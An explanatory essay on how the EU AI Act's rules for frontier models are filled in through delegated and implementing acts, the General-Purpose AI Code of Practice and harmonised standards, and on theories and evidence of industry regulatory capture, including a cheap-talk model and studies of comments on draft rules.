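# Industry influence over delegated rules and technical standards for frontier AI

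## How the details of AI law are written after the law is passed

Legislatures that regulate advanced artificial intelligence tend to put broad duties in the law and leave the details to later texts. In this process, called delegated rulemaking, the law empowers an executive or a private body to write binding or semi-binding rules. The European Union has an elaborate system of this kind for AI, made up of delegated acts, implementing acts, codes of practice, official guidelines and technical standards. The companies that must obey these texts often help write them. They know the technology well, and a badly drafted rule can cost them a great deal. People disagree about how much the companies shape the result, and the answer depends partly on the text, since the texts differ in who writes them, how they are voted on and what legal force they have.

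The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main case. Most of it concerns AI systems and their uses, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Extra duties apply to the most capable of these models because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm linked to such models. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market.

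### One duty, from the article to the checklist

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", that may arise from the models' development, sale or use. As reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the clause contains no test method and no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. A neighbouring item requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but does not name any.

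The EU AI Act's duty on systemic risk is too general for a company to plan its work from. Article 56 therefore leaves the details to codes of practice, which should cover how to identify and manage these risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, divides the duty into commitments and each commitment into measures. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, the provider must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it handles systemic risk. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the people who hold these responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture.

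Even the Code left room for doubt. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers only Commitment 8. It examines the wording, context and purpose of the commitment's three measures, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A safety team is far more likely to work from that checklist than from Article 55. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, voted on Article 55 but not on the Code or the checklist.

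### Delegated acts and the computing threshold

A delegated act is a measure by which the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplements or amends "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission drafts it after consulting experts from the member states, and no committee votes on it. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, Parliament or the Council can veto the act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. They cannot amend the text. If neither objects, the act is as binding as the law itself.

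For advanced models, the training-compute threshold in Article 51 matters more than anything else the Commission can change by delegated act. A model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to make the case itself. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when that is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Raising the threshold would help providers whose models fell below the new line more than any rewording of the Code could, because those models would no longer be presumed to belong in the class, and someone would have to establish case by case that they still did.

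The Commission seems to have been in no hurry to update the computing threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report on an internal Commission note, lists a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as set aside. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment. The threshold was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026, and there was no public sign of a delegated act by December.

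### Implementing acts and the committee's vote

Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying a law. The Commission drafts these too, but a committee of member-state representatives votes on them, a system known as comitology. The AI Act uses the "examination procedure" of Regulation 182/2011, the EU's general law on such committees. A qualified majority means at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must adopt a draft that a qualified majority supports. It may not adopt one that a qualified majority opposes, though it can submit an amended version or go to an appeal committee. When there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission may usually adopt the draft, unless a simple majority of the members opposes it or the act concerns certain fields. One of these is the protection of human health or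 safety, which might well cover a rule on systemic risk. Parliament has no veto. If it declares that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must review the draft but may keep it.

The Commission has used this procedure once for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi's *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (2025) reported that national officials would discuss the planned rules on 15 December 2025. A public consultation on the draft followed (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). On 20 July 2026, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* "in accordance with the opinion of the Artificial Intelligence Committee", the standard wording for a favourable vote. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings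 Implementing Act*.

The AI Act gave the Commission power to demand access to a model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An implementing regulation, whose title refers to "detailed arrangements for the conduct of certain proceedings", extends the list to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and allows access at every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contract they held with a provider in the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it may order a model kept off the market before formal proceedings begin. Providers get safeguards, including at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and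 a right to challenge an expert's independence. Because the regulation is framed as procedure, a search for industry influence that covered only texts labelled "safety" would miss it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* backs these procedures with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to enforce the model rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

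### Codes of practice and guidelines

A code of practice has a looser procedure. The AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" the drafting. Article 56 lets it invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part, while civil society, academics, independent experts and the rest of industry "may support the process". No legislature or committee votes on the wording. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code, including Partnership on AI itself.

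Article 56, as passed in 2024, provided for an assessment of whether a code covered the obligations in the Act. The Commission could then approve the code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the Union, which would have required a binding vote in the committee. The Commission took only the first step, issuing an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate. The AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, reached the same view.

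A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI removed the second step, approval by implementing act, with effect from 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), this approval is not strictly necessary because codes "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the change also means that member states can no longer block a code by a vote. The Board now gives an opinion, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of it.

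Article 56 still contains one implementing power, which lets the Commission set common rules if a code is missing or inadequate, again after a committee vote. The Commission has not used this power, and because it judged the Code adequate in 2025, it would presumably have to reverse that judgment first.

Providers do not have to sign the Code, but it does have "limited legal effect". A provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" and wait for the Commission to assess them. The Commission must also take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

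Guidelines are the simplest instrument. The Commission writes and publishes them, and nobody else votes on them or can veto them. They do not bind the courts, but they can still matter a good deal. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, which reprints an EU announcement, gives the working test for a general-purpose model as training with more than 10^23 operations and an ability to generate language. That figure comes from Commission guidelines. The Commission can therefore, on its own, move the threshold where the model rules begin, but it faces two possible vetoes if it moves the higher threshold, where the systemic-risk duties begin.

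### Standards that private bodies write

Harmonised standards are written outside the EU institutions. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain its role in these standards, following a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Commission's reply sets out the procedure. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of three recognised standards organisations. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are national standards organisations and committees. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and the national members vote on them. Seven Commission officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers, but they do not vote or take part in the drafting.

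When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and the request, then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities take a firm that follows the standard to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Parliament or a member state can object after citation, and the Commission may then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. The Commission has judged ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management because its concept of "risk" differs too much from the Act's. But the Commission can only accept or refuse a standard, and says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that meets the legal conditions.

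The EU's Court of Justice has explained in two judgments why a text written in this way counts as law. In the first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had sued the supplier of crushed stone that swelled beneath a building in Dublin and cracked its floors. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a document written by a private body. The Court held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had initiated and monitored the drafting, the standard gave effect to an EU directive, and the publication of its reference had given it legal effects.

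In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the standards. The Court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that "form part of EU law", because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

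The Commission reads both rulings narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the duty to disclose doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. This reading may well be legally correct, but it gives the public a right to the text only after the time for influencing it has passed. Before then, outsiders may comment on a draft only during a public enquiry stage.

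This process is not yet in use for advanced models. The current request, which the Commission issued in 2025 to replace one from 2023, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, but not the duties of model providers. The European Commission's *Article 53* lets providers rely on codes "until a harmonised standard is published", and Article 55 repeats the phrase for systemic risk. The Code is therefore meant to be temporary, though nobody has set a date for replacing it. Whoever writes the eventual standard will be able to offer companies a presumption of conformity, which the Code cannot.

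Common specifications, the public alternative to standards, are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself by implementing act after a committee vote. Like standards, they give a presumption of conformity. Article 41, as passed in 2024, allows them only after the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. The Commission has not requested standards on advanced models, so that condition is not met. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications even for high-risk systems, where standards were running late.

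| Power over advanced models | Who decides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the 10^25 threshold (Article 51) | Commission, by delegated act; Parliament or Council can veto | No sign of use; figure unchanged |
| Approve a code (Article 56) | Commission, by implementing act after a committee vote | Not used for the Code; deleted in July 2026 |
| Replace a code with common rules (Article 56) | Commission, by implementing act after a committee vote | Available, not used |
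| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | Standards bodies write; Commission decides on citation | Current request covers high-risk systems only |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | Commission, by implementing act after a committee vote | Not used; no standards request to build on |
| Procedures for evaluations and fines (Articles 92 and 101) | Commission, by implementing act after a committee vote | Used: Regulation 2026/1755 |

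### Why legislators delegate

The usual justification for delegating these details is speed. A training method can go out of date in months, and amending a statute normally takes much longer. The record so far does not support this argument well. The EU amended the AI Act itself in about eight months, from the Commission's proposal of the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to its becoming law by the following July, while the threshold that Article 51 was supposed to keep current did not change. Late standards were also one of the stated reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems in the same Omnibus.

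Expertise is a better reason for giving industry a central role in standards work. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defends that role by saying that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". This is hard to deny, but so is the Ombudsman's point that standards bodies also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about what level of safety and of protection for fundamental rights is appropriate. An engineer at an AI company may know better than any official how to measure whether a model helps people make a weapon, but it does not follow that the engineer or the company should decide how much help is acceptable.

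Legislators also delegate what they cannot agree on. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the rules for general-purpose models were added to the AI Act late, with a voluntary code to supply the detail. In November 2023, weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing that codes of conduct should govern such models instead of statutory duties. The compromise put the duties in the Act and most of their content in a code. EU treaty law requires the legislature to settle the "essential elements" of a law itself when it grants delegated powers, and how much systemic risk a company may accept seems to be one of them. But a code of practice is not a delegated act, so that restriction does not apply to it in the same way. The argument resumed once drafting of the code began. In August 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*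 (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, described the Code as having been "at the centre of heated discussions".

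## What capture means and how it could be detected

Critics often call arrangements like these regulatory capture. People apply the term to many kinds of influence, from bribery to socializing, so judging the evidence requires a definition. Here, capture means that an industry, through its own actions, repeatedly steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. This wording follows *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). *Regulatory Capture* (Hempling, 2014) uses a narrower definition that excludes bribes, threats and promised jobs, which it treats as corruption. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a company getting the rule it wanted is not enough to establish capture.

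### Why organised firms might win

The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers €50 million a year and would slightly lower a risk that everyone in Europe shares. Each developer has good reason to pay lawyers to read the draft. Hardly anyone else does, because one citizen's effort would barely affect the outcome, and citizens who did nothing would get the same protection.

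The economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulators in 1971. According to ProMarket (2021), he concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers would organise better than consumers. He claimed that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Another ProMarket article lists that line first among Stigler's weaknesses because it overclaims. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although nearly everyone now cites it for the idea.

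Stigler was thinking of rules an industry would want, such as occupational licences that keep newcomers out. His theory predicts that established firms will sometimes ask for stricter rules to burden their rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of rules with this effect. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small ones, and many small American banks closed because of the costs of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. A duty to evaluate models and keep a safety team could likewise burden small AI developers more than large ones.

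There is not much evidence that AI companies have sought regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers to entry in recent decades. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of regulation to affect competition. One interviewee thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers had yet to commercialise their products, which is no longer true. Most interviewees worried instead that companies would get weak rules or none. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture", in which firms make a regulation less robust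 than the legislature intended or the public interest requires.

A claim of capture can't be disproved if both stricter and weaker rules count as evidence for it. To test the claim, an observer has to specify in advance which rule a company would prefer, and the answer probably varies from clause to clause. A large developer might welcome an expensive reporting requirement that it already meets, but resist an outside test that could delay a release. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

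Olson's logic also gives a less clear answer when both sides are compact. The private governance paper lists schools, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens and who could lobby a regulator themselves. A publisher fighting over copyright has the same incentive to hire lawyers as an AI company does. But safety duties for systemic risk protect more or less everybody, so on Olson's reasoning developers should face the least organised opposition there.

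### Influence without persuasion

Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as a kind of matching grant. Lobbyists give sympathetic legislators information, political intelligence and labour, so those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do. Hall and Miler extend the idea to legislators who intervene in an agency's decisions. Legislators have little time and weak incentives for this work, so lobbyists supply the labour.

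On this theory, a company can affect a rule without changing anyone's opinion. A member of the European Parliament who already finds a draft too strict can send the Commission ten pages of detailed objections if a company's lawyers help write them. An investigator who compared officials' views before and after the lobbying would find no difference, and would need to examine how much work went into each position and who paid for it.

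Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, described a cruder method in a 2010 article on "information capture". Firms send a regulator more material than it can review, much of it technical and repetitive, which reduces scrutiny of the final rule. The material need not be false. If Wagner is right, groups with few staff should drop out as the documents accumulate, leaving mostly those who can pay people to read them.

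James Kwak's theory of cultural capture, set out in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume, holds that regulators may favour the views of people they see as part of their own group, people in their social networks, or people they regard as having higher status. They may do so without noticing. The theory predicts a tilt towards industry even on points where no company has lobbied, which makes cultural capture very hard to detect, since there may be no letter or meeting to find. Carpenter and Moss still require the same proof as for other forms of capture, that firms deliberately worked to change the intellectual climate and that the public lost by it.

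One event can fit several of these theories. When a developer lends an engineer to a drafting group, the engineer supplies free labour, adds to the volume of documents and brings the prestige of a leading laboratory. The engineer's presence does not show which theory is right, or whether the text would otherwise have been different.

### How much a regulator can learn from a biased expert

Officials depend on developers for much of what they know about the most capable models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this information gap, fast innovation and concentrated resources among the features that make AI prone to capture. In a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel writes that anticipating new risks may require people close to frontier development, but that a regulator that relies on companies for all its knowledge becomes easy to capture. In *Strategic Information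 Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) modeled how much information an expert conveys to a decision-maker when the two want different things.

Let θ be how much freedom a regulator can safely allow an AI model, from 0 (the tightest controls) to 1 (none). Every value is equally likely. The developer knows θ and the regulator does not. The developer sends a message that nobody can check, and the regulator then chooses a level of freedom, a. The regulator's loss is (a − θ)², so it wants a to equal θ. The developer's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it wants slightly more freedom than is safe. Both sides know b, the developer's bias. The message itself does not affect either side's loss.

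Exact reports cannot survive in this setting. If the regulator believed them, a developer with θ = 0.5 and b = 0.05 would report 0.55. The regulator would learn to subtract the difference, the developer would add more, and so on. The developer can credibly report only which interval θ falls in. The number of intervals follows in three steps:

1. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. When the regulator hears that θ lies between two neighbouring boundaries, its best choice is the midpoint.
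2. A developer exactly on a boundary tᵢ must not care which of the two neighbouring messages it sends, or developers close to the boundary would misreport. Its preferred level, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Rearranging gives tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.
3. If the lowest interval has length d, the N lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

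In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) reaches the same condition but assigns the bias to the decision-maker, so the intervals shrink instead of grow. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) find and repair errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

With b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the developer can send three distinguishable messages. With b = 1/5, it is 0.8 for two intervals and 2.4 for three, so the developer can send only two. With b = 1/4, it is exactly 1 for two intervals, which is not less than 1, so the developer can convey nothing at this bias or any larger one.

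| Bias b | Distinguishable messages | Boundaries | Average squared error if the regulator listens and decides | Average squared error if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 1/4 | None | None | 0.083 | 0.063 |

The intervals are unequal, so the regulator learns more from a developer's warning than from its reassurance. When b = 1/5, the lower message covers only the bottom tenth of the range and the upper message covers the rest. If a developer warns that its model needs very tight controls, the regulator can place the model in the most dangerous tenth. If the developer offers reassurance, the regulator learns only that the model is not in that tenth, and should allow 0.55 whatever the true value.

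The bias makes the rules less accurate, holding some AI models too tightly and others too loosely, but it does not make them laxer on average. In every row of the table, a regulator that listens and decides allows an average freedom of 0.5, which is also the average of what is safe, because it discounts what it hears. A consistent tilt towards industry would require a further assumption, such as a regulator that takes reports at face value.

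The last column gives an argument for letting engineers write technical standards, rather than always leaving the decision to officials. If the regulator let the developer choose, the developer would pick θ + b and the squared error would be b². For each bias in the table, that is smaller than the error when the regulator listens to the developer and then decides. The regulator does better by ignoring the developer and deciding alone only when b exceeds about 0.29. But if the developer chose, every rule would be too lax by b, and real regulators seldom know how large b is. Squared error also treats too much freedom and too little as equally bad, which seems wrong when the risk is a catastrophe.

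Outside testing lets someone check the developer's message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which an expert can say anything, with verifiable disclosure, in which the expert can withhold evidence but not lie. Under verifiable disclosure, the developer with the best results will disclose them. The regulator can then infer that a silent developer has something worse, which gives the developer with the next-best results a reason to disclose them too, and so on. This works only if the regulator knows what evidence the developer has. If a company runs ten evaluations and nobody outside knows about seven of them, the regulator can infer nothing from its silence about those seven. A regulator that can run its own tests, as the Commission can under its new powers of access to models, depends less on disclosure, but testing does not reduce b.

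The model has only one expert, whereas a regulator can also ask rival developers, academics and campaigners, whose biases differ. It also has only one conversation. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews versions in which further rounds of talk convey more, and one in which an expert who cares enough about a reputation for honesty reveals everything. The model assumes that the regulator wants the right outcome, so it leaves out job offers, threats and cultural capture. For frontier AI, its least realistic assumption may be that the developer knows θ. Companies are often unsure what their own models can do, and an expert who is sincerely wrong can mislead a regulator as badly as a biased one.

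### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss require anyone who claims capture to give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted with the intent of producing the shift and that its actions could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the part of the definition of capture that people most often skip. Engstrom (2013) notes that the standard definition requires it, and that anyone alleging capture must therefore address the difficult question of what policy would otherwise have been. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the answers included 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Democracy Journal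 (2015) sensibly argues against despairing over such disagreement, since people disagree about the public interest in every political debate and defining it for a regulator is no harder than defining it for anything else. For the EU's Code, the obvious yardstick is Article 55, but a strict draft and a lenient one could both be said to fulfil it.

Showing that a rule shifted toward industry's interests requires a starting point for comparison. An early draft is convenient, but drafters may include more requirements than they expect to keep, and industry may have shaped that draft too.

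Proof of action and intent is usually the hardest evidence to get, so writers on capture have often accepted substitutes. Stigler held that the true purpose of a policy "should be deduced from the actual effects". But as the economist Roger Noll observed, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In a case Carpenter and Moss discuss, large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust rule once they had complied with it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they liked the barrier it created for newcomers. He may be right, but inertia, the general difficulty of changing American rules or broad public support would also have kept the rule in place.

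A document that seems to show capture can be weak evidence of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would become more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commission did.

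The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss more or less concede this. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, and even there they find industry action hard to prove. They accept that their test will miss some real cases because they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. This choice is defensible for scholars, but it makes a failure to prove capture weak evidence that none occurred, particularly where companies lobby in private.

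They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. A safety code that industry has weakened could be a case of weak capture and still be worth having.

### From presence to capture

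Most evidence about AI rules falls well short of this standard. Presence, access, influence and capture are progressively stronger claims, and each requires evidence beyond what is needed to establish the one before it.

Presence means that a company's people are taking part. Head counts measure it, and so does industry's share of lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a figure that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Access is the chance to put a case to those who write a rule. One of their interviewees cited a count of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023, in which 77% of the meetings were with industry. A company can have access without sitting on any committee, and it can also sit on a committee where no one listens to it.

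Influence is a change in a rule that would not have happened without the actor's effort. Showing it requires some idea of what the drafters would otherwise have written, which a tally of meetings cannot provide. Statistical studies of comments on draft rules try to estimate this by comparing many rules. For a single text such as the Code, the best available evidence is usually that a company asked for specific wording, the wording then appeared, and the drafters had shown no earlier sign of moving that way. To show capture, one must also show that the change hurt the public and was part of a pattern.

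A close match between a company's request and a later draft can have explanations other than capture. The company may have been right. If a developer shows that a required test does not measure what the drafters think it does, and they drop the test, the developer has influenced the rule to the public's benefit. The drafters' stated reasons, and whether independent experts accept them, help to test this explanation. The drafters may also have shared the company's aim from the start. An official who wants more AI companies in Europe may cut reporting duties without any prompting, and safety campaigners may ask for the same strict clause as a large developer for different reasons. In such cases, it helps to know what the official proposed before the lobbying began.

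A change in politics may also weaken rules while they are being written. If an election or a new priority weakens environmental, financial and AI rules all at once, the AI companies' letters explain little of the change, whereas they explain more if only the clauses the companies complained about were weakened. Government pressure is the hardest explanation to separate from lobbying, because companies lobby governments too. Two interviewees independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. France's resistance in 2023 to statutory duties for models like Mistral's could have been national industrial policy, successful lobbying or both, so crediting the result to government or industry requires evidence of who influenced whom.

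### What 17 interviews with experts found

Wei and colleagues' study is a useful account of how people in the field think companies exert influence. It draws on 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics or researchers, six with people in American civil society, three with people at EU think tanks and one with an expert at a British think tank. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose models.

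The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, invited additions and asked which channels mattered most in AI policy at the time. These are the results for nine of the 15 channels:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem and promote default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, speak at events | 13 |
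| Academic capture | Influence researchers who then inform policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from prestige and perceived expertise | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, politicians or staff | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the process | 1 |
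| Information overload | Send more than officials can digest | 1 |

Five others each came up in three to six interviews: the revolving door between government and industry jobs, shared group identity, relationship networks, public relations, and the capture of private regulators such as auditors and standards bodies. No interviewee named private threats.

Some of the experts' points about agenda-setting apply directly to delegated rules. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they have better data, and compared debating them on those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British expert added that turning a political question into a technical one excludes groups that have a stake in it but no engineers. Other interviewees worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were becoming the template for regulation.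 The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes later research that also found a large role for framing, above all the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. Wei and colleagues themselves warn against drawing that conclusion.

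The counts show which channels come to experts' minds, not how much each one changes policy. Fifteen people who follow the same debates and read the same reporting are not 15 independent observations, and the interviewer had given them the list of channels. The sample was small and not random, and it included no company staff, who might have described meetings from the other side. The low count for information overload does not refute Wagner, because the officials who have to read the submissions are best placed to notice it, and the only government interviewees came from Congress. The study excluded beneficial influence, so it cannot be used to judge whether harmful influence is more common. It also concerns the United States at a time when no one was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI there, in Britain or in the EU. Several interviewees expected the revolving door to matter more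 once regulators had something to enforce.

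## Statistical studies of comments on draft rules

When a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and explain in the final rule how it dealt with the important ones. This procedure, called notice and comment, leaves a public record of the draft, the comments and the final rule, so researchers can look for influence across dozens of rules at once. There are too few rules on frontier AI to study this way, so the evidence comes from other fields, and the most detailed evidence concerns pollution and banking.

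### How researchers measure the effect of comments

Researchers code each request in the comments by whether it would weaken or strengthen the draft rule, then code each change between the draft and the final rule in the same way. If the changes match the requests of one kind of commenter more closely than those of others, that is evidence that this kind of commenter has influence.

Coding comments by whether they ask for a stronger or weaker rule misses some of what companies want. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) describes how Visa and Mastercard asked the US Federal Reserve to apply a rule on debit card networks to rivals such as American Express and PayPal. A coder would probably count this as a request for a stronger rule and group it with consumer advocates' requests, although it would have burdened competitors. Other firms asked for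 delay, or for vaguer wording that they could negotiate over later.

Even if researchers code every comment and rule change correctly, a correlation between them does not show that the comments caused the changes. Suppose an agency proposes 100 rules on AI models. Forty contain a technical mistake that makes them too strict, and the agency's own engineers find 80% of these mistakes and weaken the rules to fix them. The agency also weakens 10% of the other 60 rules for unrelated reasons. Comments have no effect on its decisions, but companies prefer to comment where they have a good case, so they comment on 30 of the flawed rules and 20 of the sound ones. The agency then weakens 26 of the 50 rules that companies commented on (24 flawed and 2 sound) and 12 of the 50 that they did not (8 flawed and 4 sound). A researcher who cannot tell which rules were flawed would see that the agency weakened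 52% of the rules with company comments and 24% of the rest, and might conclude that a comment more than doubles the chance of a weaker rule.

Lobbying before the draft appears causes a different error. Here are three more invented rules, each of which sets how many days of outside testing a model needs before release:

| Invented rule | Days the agency first wanted | Days in published draft | Days in final rule | Cut visible to a researcher | Cut that companies caused |
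|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: companies met officials early | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B: companies only commented | 60 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| C: officials padded the draft | 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

Officials expected complaints about rule C, so they added requirements to the draft that they could later concede. A researcher who compares drafts with final rules would rank the three rules by industry influence in exactly the wrong order.

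### What happens between the draft and the final rule

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. The influence of business also grew as its share of the comments rose. Yackee and Yackee noted that this contrasted with earlier studies. Other scholars cite one of the first, by Marissa Golden in 1998, along with other works, for the view that agencies make mostly minor changes after comments. Both findings could be right if business wins most of the arguments but those arguments are about minor changes.

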